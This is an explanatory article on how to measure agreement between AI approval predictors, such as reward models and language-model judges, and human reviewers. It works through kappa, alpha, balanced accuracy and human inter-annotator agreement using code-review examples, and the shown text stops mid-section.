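# Measuring agreement between learned approval predictors and human reviewers

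## What an approval predictor is and what it is compared with

An approval predictor is a model that outputs whether a human reviewer would accept a piece of work, or the probability that they would. The work may be a code change, a research paper or an answer to a question. Organisations want such models because people review slowly and have a growing amount of work to review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports 51% more code changes per developer per month than a year earlier and attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI coding agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. A predictor that matched the reviewers could take over part of that queue. Testing whether a predictor matches them requires first deciding which human verdict to compare it with.

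### Drexler's proposal

In his 2019 technical report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler argued that machine learning could produce broad models of human approval and disapproval. He described a future in which AI systems do much of the work of developing further AI systems and supply the results as separate services, with no single all-purpose agent in charge. Basic research would need only loose direction from people, but the value and safety of applications would usually depend on human guidance. He thought explicit rules and direct instructions were inadequate for some of that guidance, because avoiding unwanted behaviour can require a broad understanding of human preferences. A model of approval would help by giving a development system sensible defaults for what an application should do, and constraints on actions and side effects that people would object to.

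Drexler suggested training the models on the existing record of human reactions. He quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that "almost everything ever written down is about people doing things", with other people having opinions about it. News, court records, novels, advice columns and moral philosophy all contain such reactions. He also suggested a crowd-sourcing system in which participants look for difficult cases that the model gets wrong, which then become new training examples. He did not expect the models to be complete, and he wanted systems to seek human advice where approval was uncertain. He thought the criteria might be fairly simple for a self-driving car but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. A model for general use would also have to account for differences in what people approve of.

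Drexler distinguished predicting whether people would approve of an event from predicting whether the event will happen. Suppose an approval model receives a plan to delete all customer backups to free disk space. The harm is clear from the description, so the model can predict that reviewers would object. Now suppose it receives a routine-looking change that will bring down a server through an interaction nobody foresaw. The model correctly predicts approval, because a reviewer would have approved the change. Drexler therefore claimed only that approval models can be effective against misguided or perverse plans, whose intended consequences can be assessed, and that they may fail on consequences nobody could predict.

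Meta's review system gives the two tasks to different components. A machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score ("diff" is Meta's word for a code change) estimates how likely a change is to cause a harmful outcome, mainly a production incident. Adams and colleagues illustrate the aim with the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. A separate language model reads the change and accepts or rejects it. It accepts only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change falls into a category that Meta lists as safe, such as removing dead code or adding tests. Engineers can check the risk score against the incident log, but they need human reviewers' decisions to measure agreement with the language model's.

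### Three common forms

The most direct way to build an approval predictor is to train a classifier on past accept and reject decisions. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) does this with AIDev, a collection of pull requests (code changes proposed to a project's maintainers) from both people and AI agents. The label was whether the maintainers merged the request or closed it unmerged. The inputs were all visible at submission: the length of the title and description, the number of lines and files changed, the popularity of the project, and the hour of the day. The model did not analyse what the code did.

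Their best classifier, a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, correctly predicted the outcome of 92.0% of requests. Always predicting "merged" would have been correct for 91.8%. The forest had still learned a little. Given one merged and one closed request at random, it scored the merged one higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lengths of the description and title ranked above most measures of the size of the change. Pansuriya and colleagues recommend using such models as advice for sorting a queue, not for making decisions, which seems right given these results. Such a classifier learns whatever correlated with acceptance in the past, including things no reviewer was considering.

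A reward model learns from comparisons. People see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one, and the model learns a score *r* that accounts for their choices. Under the usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers output *a* to output *b* is

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises that chance to about 88%. Developers use these scores as the reward signal when they train other models. Drexler cited early work by Christiano and colleagues in which a learned model of an observer's approval enabled a system to learn difficult tasks. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. A reward model can therefore rank two code changes without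 showing whether a reviewer would accept either of them. Predicting acceptance also requires a cut-off score, and choosing one well requires data on reviewers' accept and reject decisions.

Preference data is expensive to collect, so many researchers have turned to a third form, the language-model judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method as giving an existing language model the instructions that a human labeller would receive. A widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a chat evaluation, instructs the model to compare two answers impartially on helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities. It also instructs the model not to favour the longer answer or the one that comes first, and to give a short explanation before its verdict. Other prompts call for a grade on a single output or, as at Meta, for acceptance or rejection.

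A team can have a judge of this kind running in an afternoon because it needs no archive of past decisions. For the same reason, it may be built without any information about how that team's reviewers decide. Its prompt describes good work in general terms, and the team may reject changes for reasons nobody has written down. The team then has to compare the judge's judgments with the reviewers' to show that they agree.

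### Which human verdict

The reference judgment is the human verdict that a predictor is scored against. "Human approval" can mean several different reference judgments: one reviewer's verdict after thirty seconds, the same reviewer's verdict after an hour of checking, the majority verdict of several reviewers who voted separately, or an adjudicated decision, which reviewers reach by discussing the item until they agree. A predictor that matches one of these may not match another.

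Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, asked whether a model could learn to predict slow, considered judgments from many quick judgments and a few slow ones. People usually want predictions of considered judgments, such as a researcher's rating of a paper after a careful reading, but each of these can take hours to make. Quick judgments, such as clicks and likes, take very little time.

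More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In the first, they estimated quantities without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds and could revise it during the next 60 seconds and again during a further 180. In the second, they judged claims by American politicians and journalists. They could use a search engine, and the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The models then predicted slow judgments held back from training. Their predictions were scored by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the person's, so lower is better.

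On the political claims, one of the two best models had an error of 0.123 when its training data included all the remaining slow judgments. The error rose only to 0.127 when the team removed the slow judgments from 97% of the person-question pairs in the training data. This result leaves open whether quick judgments can replace slow ones, and Evans and colleagues advise against relying on their dataset. The quick and slow judgments were more alike than they had hoped, which left little difference for a model to learn. They also could not tell real variation between participants from noise, and always answering 50% already gave an error of 0.137. The experiment does give a reason to ask how long the reviewers behind any training set spent on each item, but that information is often missing. Academic referees, as the team notes, do not disclose whether they took ten minutes or two hours.

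A reviewer's standard can also change over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people in the AIDev collection who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The overall share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% between the first tenth of the reviewers' experience and the last. Approval of human-written requests in the same projects did not rise over the period. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but they had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. The agents also received updates during those months, so some or all of the rise may have been deserved. Either way, a predictor fitted to the earlier verdicts could look too strict when compared with the later ones.

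The two AIDev studies also report very different approval rates. Pansuriya and colleagues count a pull request as accepted if the maintainers eventually merged it, and about 92% were. Yu and colleagues look at individual reviews, and about a third are marked "approved" rather than asking for changes or only commenting. The samples differ, so the definitions do not explain the whole gap. Still, predicting whether a request will be merged is a different task from predicting whether a review will approve it, even on the same project.

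When several reviewers look at each item, the predictor is usually compared with either their majority vote or an adjudicated decision. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (2018) used images that had both separate grades from individual specialists and a single grade that a group of doctors settled by discussion. Discussion lets reviewers tell each other what they noticed. If two of three reviewers miss a security hole that the third sees, a majority vote accepts the change, but the three would probably have rejected it if they had talked first.

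How much this choice changes a predictor's score seems to vary by task. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026), a language model generally scored higher against the consensus of two raters than against one of the two picked at random, though the results were close for most variables. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared two ways of settling disagreements about which cells in a tumour were dividing. The detection model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious detections, was 0.791 when a third pathologist cast the deciding vote and 0.790 when the original pathologists reached a consensus. The two procedures' counts of dividing cells differed by only 0.22%, so similar scores were to be expected. Code review and paper review leave more room for disagreement than counting cells, so the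 choice of reference may affect scores there.

### Approval and correctness

Each of these references is a human verdict, which can be wrong or hesitant. Evans and colleagues tested the difference between predicting approval and being correct with a "clairvoyant" model, which was given the true answer to every question and predicted that each person would give that answer with full confidence. Its error in predicting people's judgments of the political claims was 0.242, far worse than the 0.137 for always answering 50%.

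Much of that error probably comes from people hedging rather than being fooled. Participants seldom leaned firmly towards the wrong answer, but they often weren't fully certain of the right one. If someone gives a true claim a 70% probability, the clairvoyant prediction is off by 0.3, while the 50% guess is off by only 0.2. A second version of the model used the true answer to look up the probability that people typically gave in such cases. Its error was 0.112, lower than that of any model without the answers. Knowing the truth therefore helps predict a verdict when the model also accounts for how people respond to it. The "truth" here was itself the verdict of professional fact-checkers, which the team call an especially slow expert judgment.

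A predictor that reproduces its reviewers' decisions exactly will also accept every bug they would have missed, which is a concern for teams that automate review.

### The four possible outcomes

In a hypothetical example, an automated development pipeline submits 1,000 code changes. Human reviewers would accept 900 and reject 100, and their verdict is the reference judgment. Predictor A gives its own verdict on each change.

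| | Reviewers would accept | Reviewers would reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor A accepts** | 880 | 60 |
| **Predictor A rejects** | 20 | 40 |

The 880 are changes that both Predictor A and the reviewers would accept, and the 40 are changes that both would reject. The 60 are false approvals, which Predictor A accepts but the reviewers would reject. If the pipeline acts on the predictor alone, these changes go into the product. The 20 are false rejections, which Predictor A rejects but the reviewers would accept. These errors cause delay or rework. "False" means only that the predictor disagrees with the reviewers, whose judgment is the reference. The reviewers may be wrong about some of the 60, and some of the 880 may contain faults that neither the predictor nor the reviewers caught.

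## Agreement rates and correction for chance

The simplest way to score a predictor is by observed agreement. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives the formula as the number of items on which the model and the human gave the same result, divided by the total number of items. Predictor A and the reviewers both accept 880 of the 1,000 changes and both reject 40, so their observed agreement is 920 out of 1,000, or 92%.

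That figure is high partly because most of the changes are acceptable. A rule that accepts every change would agree with the reviewers on 900 of them, or 90%, so Predictor A is only 2 percentage points better. Pansuriya and colleagues' pull-request classifier beat always answering "merged" by a similarly small margin. A University of York teaching page, *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, gives an example in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects even though their ratings are statistically independent.

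### Cohen's kappa

The usual remedy is to estimate how often two judges would agree by chance and give credit only for agreement beyond that. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, does this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To find the chance agreement for Predictor A, imagine shuffling its 940 acceptances and 60 rejections at random among the 1,000 changes. Reviewers accept 90% of changes, so about 846 of the 940 acceptances would fall on changes that reviewers also accept. About 6 of the 60 rejections would fall on changes that they also reject. Chance agreement is therefore 852 out of 1,000, or 85.2%, and

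κ = (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) = 0.068 / 0.148 ≈ 0.46

Predictor A's agreement rate is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Shuffling the verdicts of the rule that accepts everything makes no difference, because they are all the same. Its chance agreement and observed agreement are both 90%, so its kappa is 0. A negative kappa means that two judges agree less often than expected by chance.

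This form of kappa requires two judges who have each given a verdict on every item, and it counts all disagreements equally. It calculates chance agreement by assuming that each judge gives verdicts independently of the other, at that judge's own overall rate, which is not how anyone reviews code. The 85.2% is a baseline for comparison and doesn't mean that 852 of the verdicts were guesses.

### Krippendorff's alpha

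Real review records are often untidier than this. One change may have two reviewers and the next five, and some teams score work from 1 to 5 instead of accepting or rejecting it. Krippendorff's alpha covers these cases. Its general form is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out, alpha applies to any number of observers, to categories, ranks or numerical scores, and to data with gaps. With numerical scores, disagreements count by the square of the difference, so a 1 against a 5 weighs sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. For two judges and two possible verdicts, the formula reduces to

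α = 1 − (*n* − 1) × *d* / (*n*₀ × *n*₁)

Here *n* is the total number of verdicts (two per item), *d* is the number of items on which the judges differ, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of 0 and 1 verdicts. In Krippendorff's example, Meg and Owen judge ten items and differ on four. Of their 20 verdicts, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, so alpha is 1 − 19 × 4 / (14 × 6), or about 0.095. They agreed on 60% of the items, which is barely better than chance.

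Predictor A and the reviewers together give 2,000 verdicts, 1,840 acceptances and 160 rejections, and they disagree on 80 changes. Alpha is 0.457, almost the same as the kappa of 0.459.

Kappa calculates chance agreement from each judge's own approval rate, while alpha calculates it from the pooled verdicts, as if the judges were interchangeable. For example, the rule that accepts everything has a kappa of 0 but an alpha of −0.05, because its approval rate is unlike the reviewers'. Pooling makes sense for measuring agreement within a team of reviewers, but less sense for comparing a predictor with a reference judgment, since nobody regards those two as interchangeable before the test.

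### When rejections are rare

Both coefficients depend on how common each verdict is. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the problem in 1990 as two paradoxes of kappa. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives examples of both. In one table, two raters each say yes about half the time and agree on 85 of 100 cases, and kappa is 0.70. In another, one rater says yes to 90 cases and the other to 85. They again agree on 85, but kappa is 0.32 because chance agreement rises from 50% to 78%, which leaves much less room to do better than chance.

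Kappa can fall when a pipeline improves, even if the predictor is as good as before at recognising each kind of change. Suppose reviewers would now reject only 10 of 1,000 changes, while Predictor A still accepts 97.8% of the changes they accept and rejects 40% of the ones they reject. Observed agreement rises to 97.2%, but kappa falls to 0.21. Two teams with different approval rates therefore can't compare their predictors by kappa alone. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for raters of fixed ability and finds that the effect becomes evident once one verdict makes up more than about 60% of cases. An approval rate of 90% is well within that range.

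The second paradox is that, for the same observed agreement, kappa can be higher when the raters differ more in how often they say yes. Among Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables with 60% observed agreement, kappa is 0.17 when both raters say yes to 60 of 100 cases, and 0.26 when one says yes to 60 and the other to 30.

High agreement with low kappa also occurs among language-model judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared such judges with one another and found several cases where percentage overlap was high but chance-corrected agreement was near zero or negative. It recommends reporting both figures.

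Some statisticians have proposed coefficients that stay steadier than kappa when one verdict dominates. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) introduced one called AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two verdicts, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two judges' approval rates. It gets smaller as one verdict becomes more dominant. For Predictor A it is 14.7%, and AC1 is 0.91.

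However, the rule that accepts everything also gets an AC1 of 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, on which Predictor A scores 0.91 and the rule scores 0.90. Both measures avoid the paradox by staying close to observed agreement, so they also fail to reveal when a judge never rejects anything. That may be acceptable when two doctors are checking whether they apply a definition in the same way. For an approval predictor, the low kappa is at least partly justified, because the sample contains few rejections and the predictor has not shown that it can find them.

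### Accepted and rejected items separately

Cicchetti and Feinstein's solution was to report agreement separately for positive and negative decisions instead of as a single number. Agreement on a verdict is twice the number of items on which both judges gave it, divided by the sum of the number of times each judge gave it. Predictor A and the reviewers have 95.7% agreement on acceptances (1,760 out of 1,840) and 50% on rejections (80 out of 160).

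When the reviewers' verdict is the reference, starting from their decisions is more direct. Predictor A accepts 880 of the 900 changes they would accept, or 97.8%, but it rejects only 40 of the 100 they would reject and accepts the other 60. A team that merges changes automatically also needs the accepted-output error rate, the share of automatically accepted changes that are false approvals. Here it is 60 out of 940, or 6.4%. This rate depends on the quality of the incoming changes as well as on the predictor. In the improved pipeline, with 10 bad changes per 1,000, the same predictor would make 6 false approvals among 974 acceptances, or 0.6%.

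*Reliability and measurement error*, a University of California, San Francisco text, gives a more extreme example. Two radiologists read 200 scans and agree on 95% of them. Each calls five scans abnormal, but they never pick the same one. They agree only on scans they both call normal, which the 95% figure alone does not show.

Predictors with similar kappas can also make different kinds of errors. The table below adds a hypothetical stricter predictor, which rejects 80 of the 100 bad changes but also 121 of the 900 good ones.

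| | Accept everything | Predictor A | Stricter predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observed agreement** | 90% | 92% | 85.9% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| **Agreement where reviewers accept** | 100% | 97.8% | 86.6% |
| **Agreement where reviewers reject** | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| **Accepted-output error rate** | 10% | 6.4% | 2.5% |

The stricter predictor has lower observed agreement than accepting everything, and its kappa is level with Predictor A's. It accepts a third as many bad changes as Predictor A but makes 101 more false rejections. Which predictor a team should choose depends on how much harm a bad merge does compared with an unnecessary rejection, which agreement coefficients don't measure.

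Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using the plain average of the two class-specific rates instead. This average is 50% for the rule that accepts everything, 68.9% for Predictor A and 83.3% for the stricter predictor. Unlike observed agreement or kappa, it doesn't depend on the mix of good and bad items, as long as the two rates stay the same.

Their main reason concerns a different use of judges, comparing systems by how often they misbehave. Suppose reviewers would reject 10% of the changes from one version of the pipeline and 20% from another. Predictor A catches 40% of bad changes and wrongly rejects 2.2% of good ones, so it would reject 6.0% of the first version's changes and 9.8% of the second's. The real difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 3.8. The shrinkage factor, 0.378, is the catch rate minus the wrongful-rejection rate, known as Youden's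 *J*. Balanced accuracy is (*J* + 1)/2, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy also preserves such differences best.

In an example from their own work, Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 labelled items, 8.3% of which were safety violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and the second caught 57%. The second had higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the many harmless items. The first had higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 against 0.75.

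They also ran 100,000 simulated contests between three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking models in 75.2% of them, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. They drew each judge's rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so many judges were worse than guessing. Balanced accuracy's advantage may be smaller among judges a team would seriously consider.

Collot and colleagues reject kappa and alpha, arguing that these measure consistency between two labellers, while a judge should be measured against the truth. That argument is weaker for approval predictors, whose reference is itself a human verdict. Their point about the mix of classes holds in either case. However, balanced accuracy still gives equal weight to the two kinds of item, and a team may want to weight errors on them differently.

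Reporting the two classes separately takes more data than one might expect. A test on 200 changes from the example pipeline would contain about 20 that reviewers reject. If the predictor caught 8 of them, its estimated detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 22% to 61%. Most of the effort in building a good test therefore goes into finding enough rejected work.

### The labels "moderate" and "substantial"

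A team that reports Predictor A's kappa of 0.46 will probably call it "moderate agreement". The term comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which labels values below 0 "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch used the labels in a statistical methods paper to keep the vocabulary consistent. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans each sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch did not derive the cut-offs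 from the consequences of a wrong diagnosis or from a study of how much agreement a decision needs.

The labels also omit everything that kappa omits. Predictor A and the stricter predictor are both "moderate", although Predictor A misses 60 bad changes and the stricter one misses 20. If the pipeline improved as described earlier, Predictor A would drop from "moderate" to the bottom of "fair" without any change in its ability. A label shows roughly where a number falls on a familiar scale, but whether 0.46 is enough to merge code without a human has to be argued from the errors and their consequences.

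### Coefficients that coincide on yes-or-no verdicts

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveyed 24 recent papers on language-model judges and similar evaluators. Papers with graded scores tended to report several correlation coefficients together, while those with yes-or-no verdicts or pairwise choices reported accuracy, agreement or win rates. The papers differed in how they handled ties, refusals and invalid outputs, and they almost never explained this handling as a deliberate choice.

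Rao and Callison-Burch then show that five common statistics are equal when both judges give only two verdicts: Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. If acceptances are coded as 1 and rejections as 0, ranking just replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers. This doesn't change the correlation, just as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit wouldn't.

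Kendall's correlation starts from pairs of items. Take one of the 880 changes that both judges accept and one of the 40 that both reject, and the judges put the pair in the same order. There are 880 × 40 = 35,200 such pairs. The 60 false approvals and 20 false rejections give 60 × 20 = 1,200 pairs that the judges put in opposite orders. Reviewers distinguish 900 × 100 = 90,000 pairs in all, and the predictor distinguishes 940 × 60 = 56,400. Kendall's correlation, in the version that corrects for ties, is

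(35,200 − 1,200) / √(90,000 × 56,400) ≈ 0.48

The same expression gives the phi coefficient, which is also called the Matthews correlation coefficient when there are two classes. A report that lists all five statistics for Predictor A would print 0.48 five times and seem to have five pieces of evidence.

Kappa has the same numerator as phi, apart from a factor of 2, but a different denominator. The two are equal when the predictor and the reviewers approve at the same rate; otherwise kappa is closer to zero. For Predictor A, kappa is 0.459 and phi is 0.477. They differ slightly because Predictor A gave 940 approvals and the reviewers gave 900. A wider gap would suggest that the predictor had become noticeably more lenient or more strict than the reviewers, but would not show which. Predictor A made 60 false approvals and 20 false rejections, and swapping those two counts would leave both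 kappa and phi unchanged. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore ask for the full table of four outcomes, or at least enough separate rates to tell a lenient judge from a strict one.

Their own survey suggests that researchers rarely make the mistake of reporting one number several times. Most of the papers with multiple correlations used graded scores, for which the coefficients do differ. Failing to explain how awkward outputs were handled looks like the more common problem, and the handling can change the result. In one worked example, a judge and a human each label 100 items as met, unmet or impossible to assess. Dropping every item that either of them could not assess leaves 70 items, with 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Keeping "impossible to assess" as a third verdict gives 60% agreement and a kappa of 0.37 on all 100 items. Both results are correct, but the first covers only the items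 that both the judge and the human labelled as met or unmet.

### High correlation with poor agreement

With graded scores, correlation does not detect a constant difference between a judge and the reviewers. Suppose reviewers give half of a set of answers 0.5 and the other half 1, while a judge gives those halves 0 and 0.5, respectively. The judge's scores are always 0.5 lower, so the correlation is 1. But the judge and reviewers never give an answer the same score, and kappa is −0.33. A pipeline that accepted only answers scoring 1 would accept half of them based on the reviewers' scores, but none based on the judge's.

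In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) had 54 language models judge 1,994 answers to questions about documents. Three trained annotators also scored every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to how well it matched a known correct answer. The team first selected the 36 models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. They then computed each model's kappa with each annotator and compared the average with the annotators' kappa among themselves, which was 0.801. Of the 36 models, 27 came within one standard deviation of the human level or exceeded it, while the other nine fell short despite passing the correlation test.

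GPT-4o was one of the nine, with a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728. That is well below the human figure, but it is not poor agreement. The paper's example of a 0.95 correlation with a kappa of 0.45 is a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 points too low. Among the real models, the five with the highest correlations also had the five highest kappas. In this experiment, correlation was useful for finding the best judges but unreliable for telling which of the middling ones agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

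The line between passing and failing is also less firm than the count of 27 suggests. The standard deviation comes from only three numbers, the kappas of the three pairs of annotators, and the comparison changes with the model being tested. Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly higher kappa than GPT-4o (0.730 against 0.728), but Han and colleagues place it 2.73 standard deviations below the human average and GPT-4o only 1.55 below. The task was also fairly easy to agree on, because everyone had the correct answer in front of them. Reviewers deciding whether to accept a code change or a paper have no such answer.

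## Disagreement between human reviewers as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.71 between a language-model judge and human reviewers could be close to the best achievable or poor, depending on inter-annotator agreement, which is how far the reviewers agree with one another on the same items. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports both figures. Six people each decided whether 30 model responses broke a given rule. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Pairs of people who labelled the same responses agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, so the judge agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another.

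The same gap between a judge's scores and human scores would look much worse if the human reviewers hardly ever disagreed with each other. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators scored model responses, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. If a judge's scores differed widely from theirs, disagreement among the annotators would probably not explain the difference.

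Low human agreement can also be a reason to stop automating a judgment. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had people and language-model judges grade AI agents' explanations of how parts of a neural network work. On whether the plan for checking the explanation was sound, the judges' kappa with people was only 0.48, and the people also agreed less with each other. The team left that criterion out of the benchmark's official scores.

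### The same items and the same metric

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond when a user disputes their answer. A language-model judge labelled each response according to whether the chatbot maintained, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim. The judge's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, and the kappa between that expert and a second one was 0.54. Alnasser and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the difficulty lies in the categories. Merging the four categories into two, roughly "kept" and "dropped", raised both kappas to 0.67.

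However, the first kappa covers 320 responses and the second covers only 100 of them. The two experts agreed on 69 of those 100, and the judge matched their shared verdict on just 31 of the 69 (44.9%). Even if the judge had sided with the first expert on all 31 responses where the experts differed, it would have matched that expert on only 62 of the 100, fewer than the 69 on which the experts matched each other. The reported figures therefore imply that the judge was below the human level on those 100 responses and did better on the other 220. The judge did much better on the other three aspects it labelled, such as whether the chatbot pushed back, matching the experts' shared verdict 84% to 96% of the time.

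Averaging can also make a comparison unfair. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares the mean score of three judges with the mean score of three people and finds a correlation of 0.78. It describes this as at least as high as the agreement among the people, whose individual scores had a correlation of about 0.71. But averaging three people's scores removes some of each person's noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result on the reliability of averages, estimates the correlation between two separate panels of three such people as

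3 × 0.71 / (1 + 2 × 0.71) ≈ 0.88

Next to 0.88, the judges' 0.78 falls short.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) has a similar mismatch, because it compares its judges with the combined labels of five experts but compares the experts with one another in pairs. It also reports a fairer comparison, in which the judges' kappas with individual experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 and those between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91.

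The human labels should also be independent of the model, because labels that people revise after seeing a model's comments will tend to agree better with that model. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) calculated agreement from the labels its annotators gave before GPT-5.2 flagged possible problems for them to reconsider.

### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

Even a fair comparison needs care, because a predictor can agree with reviewers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that each code change either is or isn't acceptable, whatever anyone says about it. Two reviewers are each right about 90% of changes, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

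0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%

A predictor that is always right agrees with a reviewer whenever that reviewer is right, which is 90% of the time.

More generally, if a reviewer is right with probability *p* and the predictor with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*)

Replacing *m* with a second reviewer's accuracy, *q*, gives the agreement between the two reviewers. The predictor's agreement with the first reviewer minus the second reviewer's is (*m* − *q*)(2*p* − 1). If the first reviewer is right more than half the time, this difference is positive whenever the predictor is more accurate than the second reviewer. A predictor that is right 95% of the time would agree with the first reviewer on 86% of changes, 4 percentage points more than the second reviewer would.

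Many researchers have treated human agreement as the upper limit of what a model can achieve. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), quote six papers that state this explicitly. None cites a source for the claim, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional search service could find one. They did find 20 language-processing systems that had scored above human agreement.

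Some of these counterexamples may be weaker than they look, because they usually compare a system's F1 score with the annotators' agreement. Boguslav and Cohen note that F1 and kappa are about the same when chance agreement is close to zero, as when people mark names in a text. On other tasks they can differ widely. Predictor A, for example, has an F1 score of 95.7% for acceptances but a kappa of 0.46.

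The evidence that human agreement limits model performance comes from where models stop improving. Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, trained classifiers to recognise the sentiment of tweets in 13 languages. They proposed that human agreement is roughly an upper bound, and measured both people and classifiers with Krippendorff's alpha. The classifier came close to the annotators' agreement on three datasets, including the Polish and Slovenian ones, but a gap remained on three others, including English. These results are consistent with a limit, but a classifier that has come close to the human level might still exceed it with better data or a better method.

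Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other, measuring both kinds of agreement with the same metric. Two simulated annotators accepted or rejected each item at random, with a probability that depended on one feature of the item. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels had an average kappa of 0.35 with the annotators, compared with 0.16 between the annotators themselves. The model agreed with them more because it always gave the likelier verdict, while their own verdicts varied by chance. When the annotators had different thresholds, the model learned one between the two, which was closer to each of theirs than theirs were to each other.

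In Richie and colleagues' second experiment, the model fell below human agreement in 8 of the 54 settings. In all eight, the annotators were using a feature that the model couldn't see. An approval predictor may often lack information that reviewers have, such as that the company is about to retire the module a change improves. Richie and colleagues suggest that missing information is why older models usually stayed below the human level. Their simulations are very simple, but one valid counterexample is enough to refute the claim that human agreement is a strict ceiling on model performance. Human agreement still gives a rough idea of how well a model is likely to do. Across the systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected, performance tended to be higher where people agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

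A model can also exceed the rate of agreement between human reviewers by learning the habits of particular reviewers. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models trained to classify EEG recordings as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies had found that raters agree on about 82% to 88% of such recordings. Models exceeded this range on a dataset labeled entirely by one team, apparently because a model can learn to reproduce that team's judgment, including its mistakes.

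### Errors that the predictor shares with reviewers

Suppose a predictor is right 86% of the time, while the two reviewers in the earlier example are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the predictor agrees with each reviewer on 78.8% of changes, below the human level of 82%. But suppose the predictor learned from these reviewers' past approvals. One reviewer tends to overlook missing input checks and the other timing bugs, and the predictor has learned to let both kinds of problem through. The predictor and a given reviewer are now both wrong on 6% of all changes.

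| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor right** | 82% | 4% |
| **Predictor wrong** | 8% | 6% |

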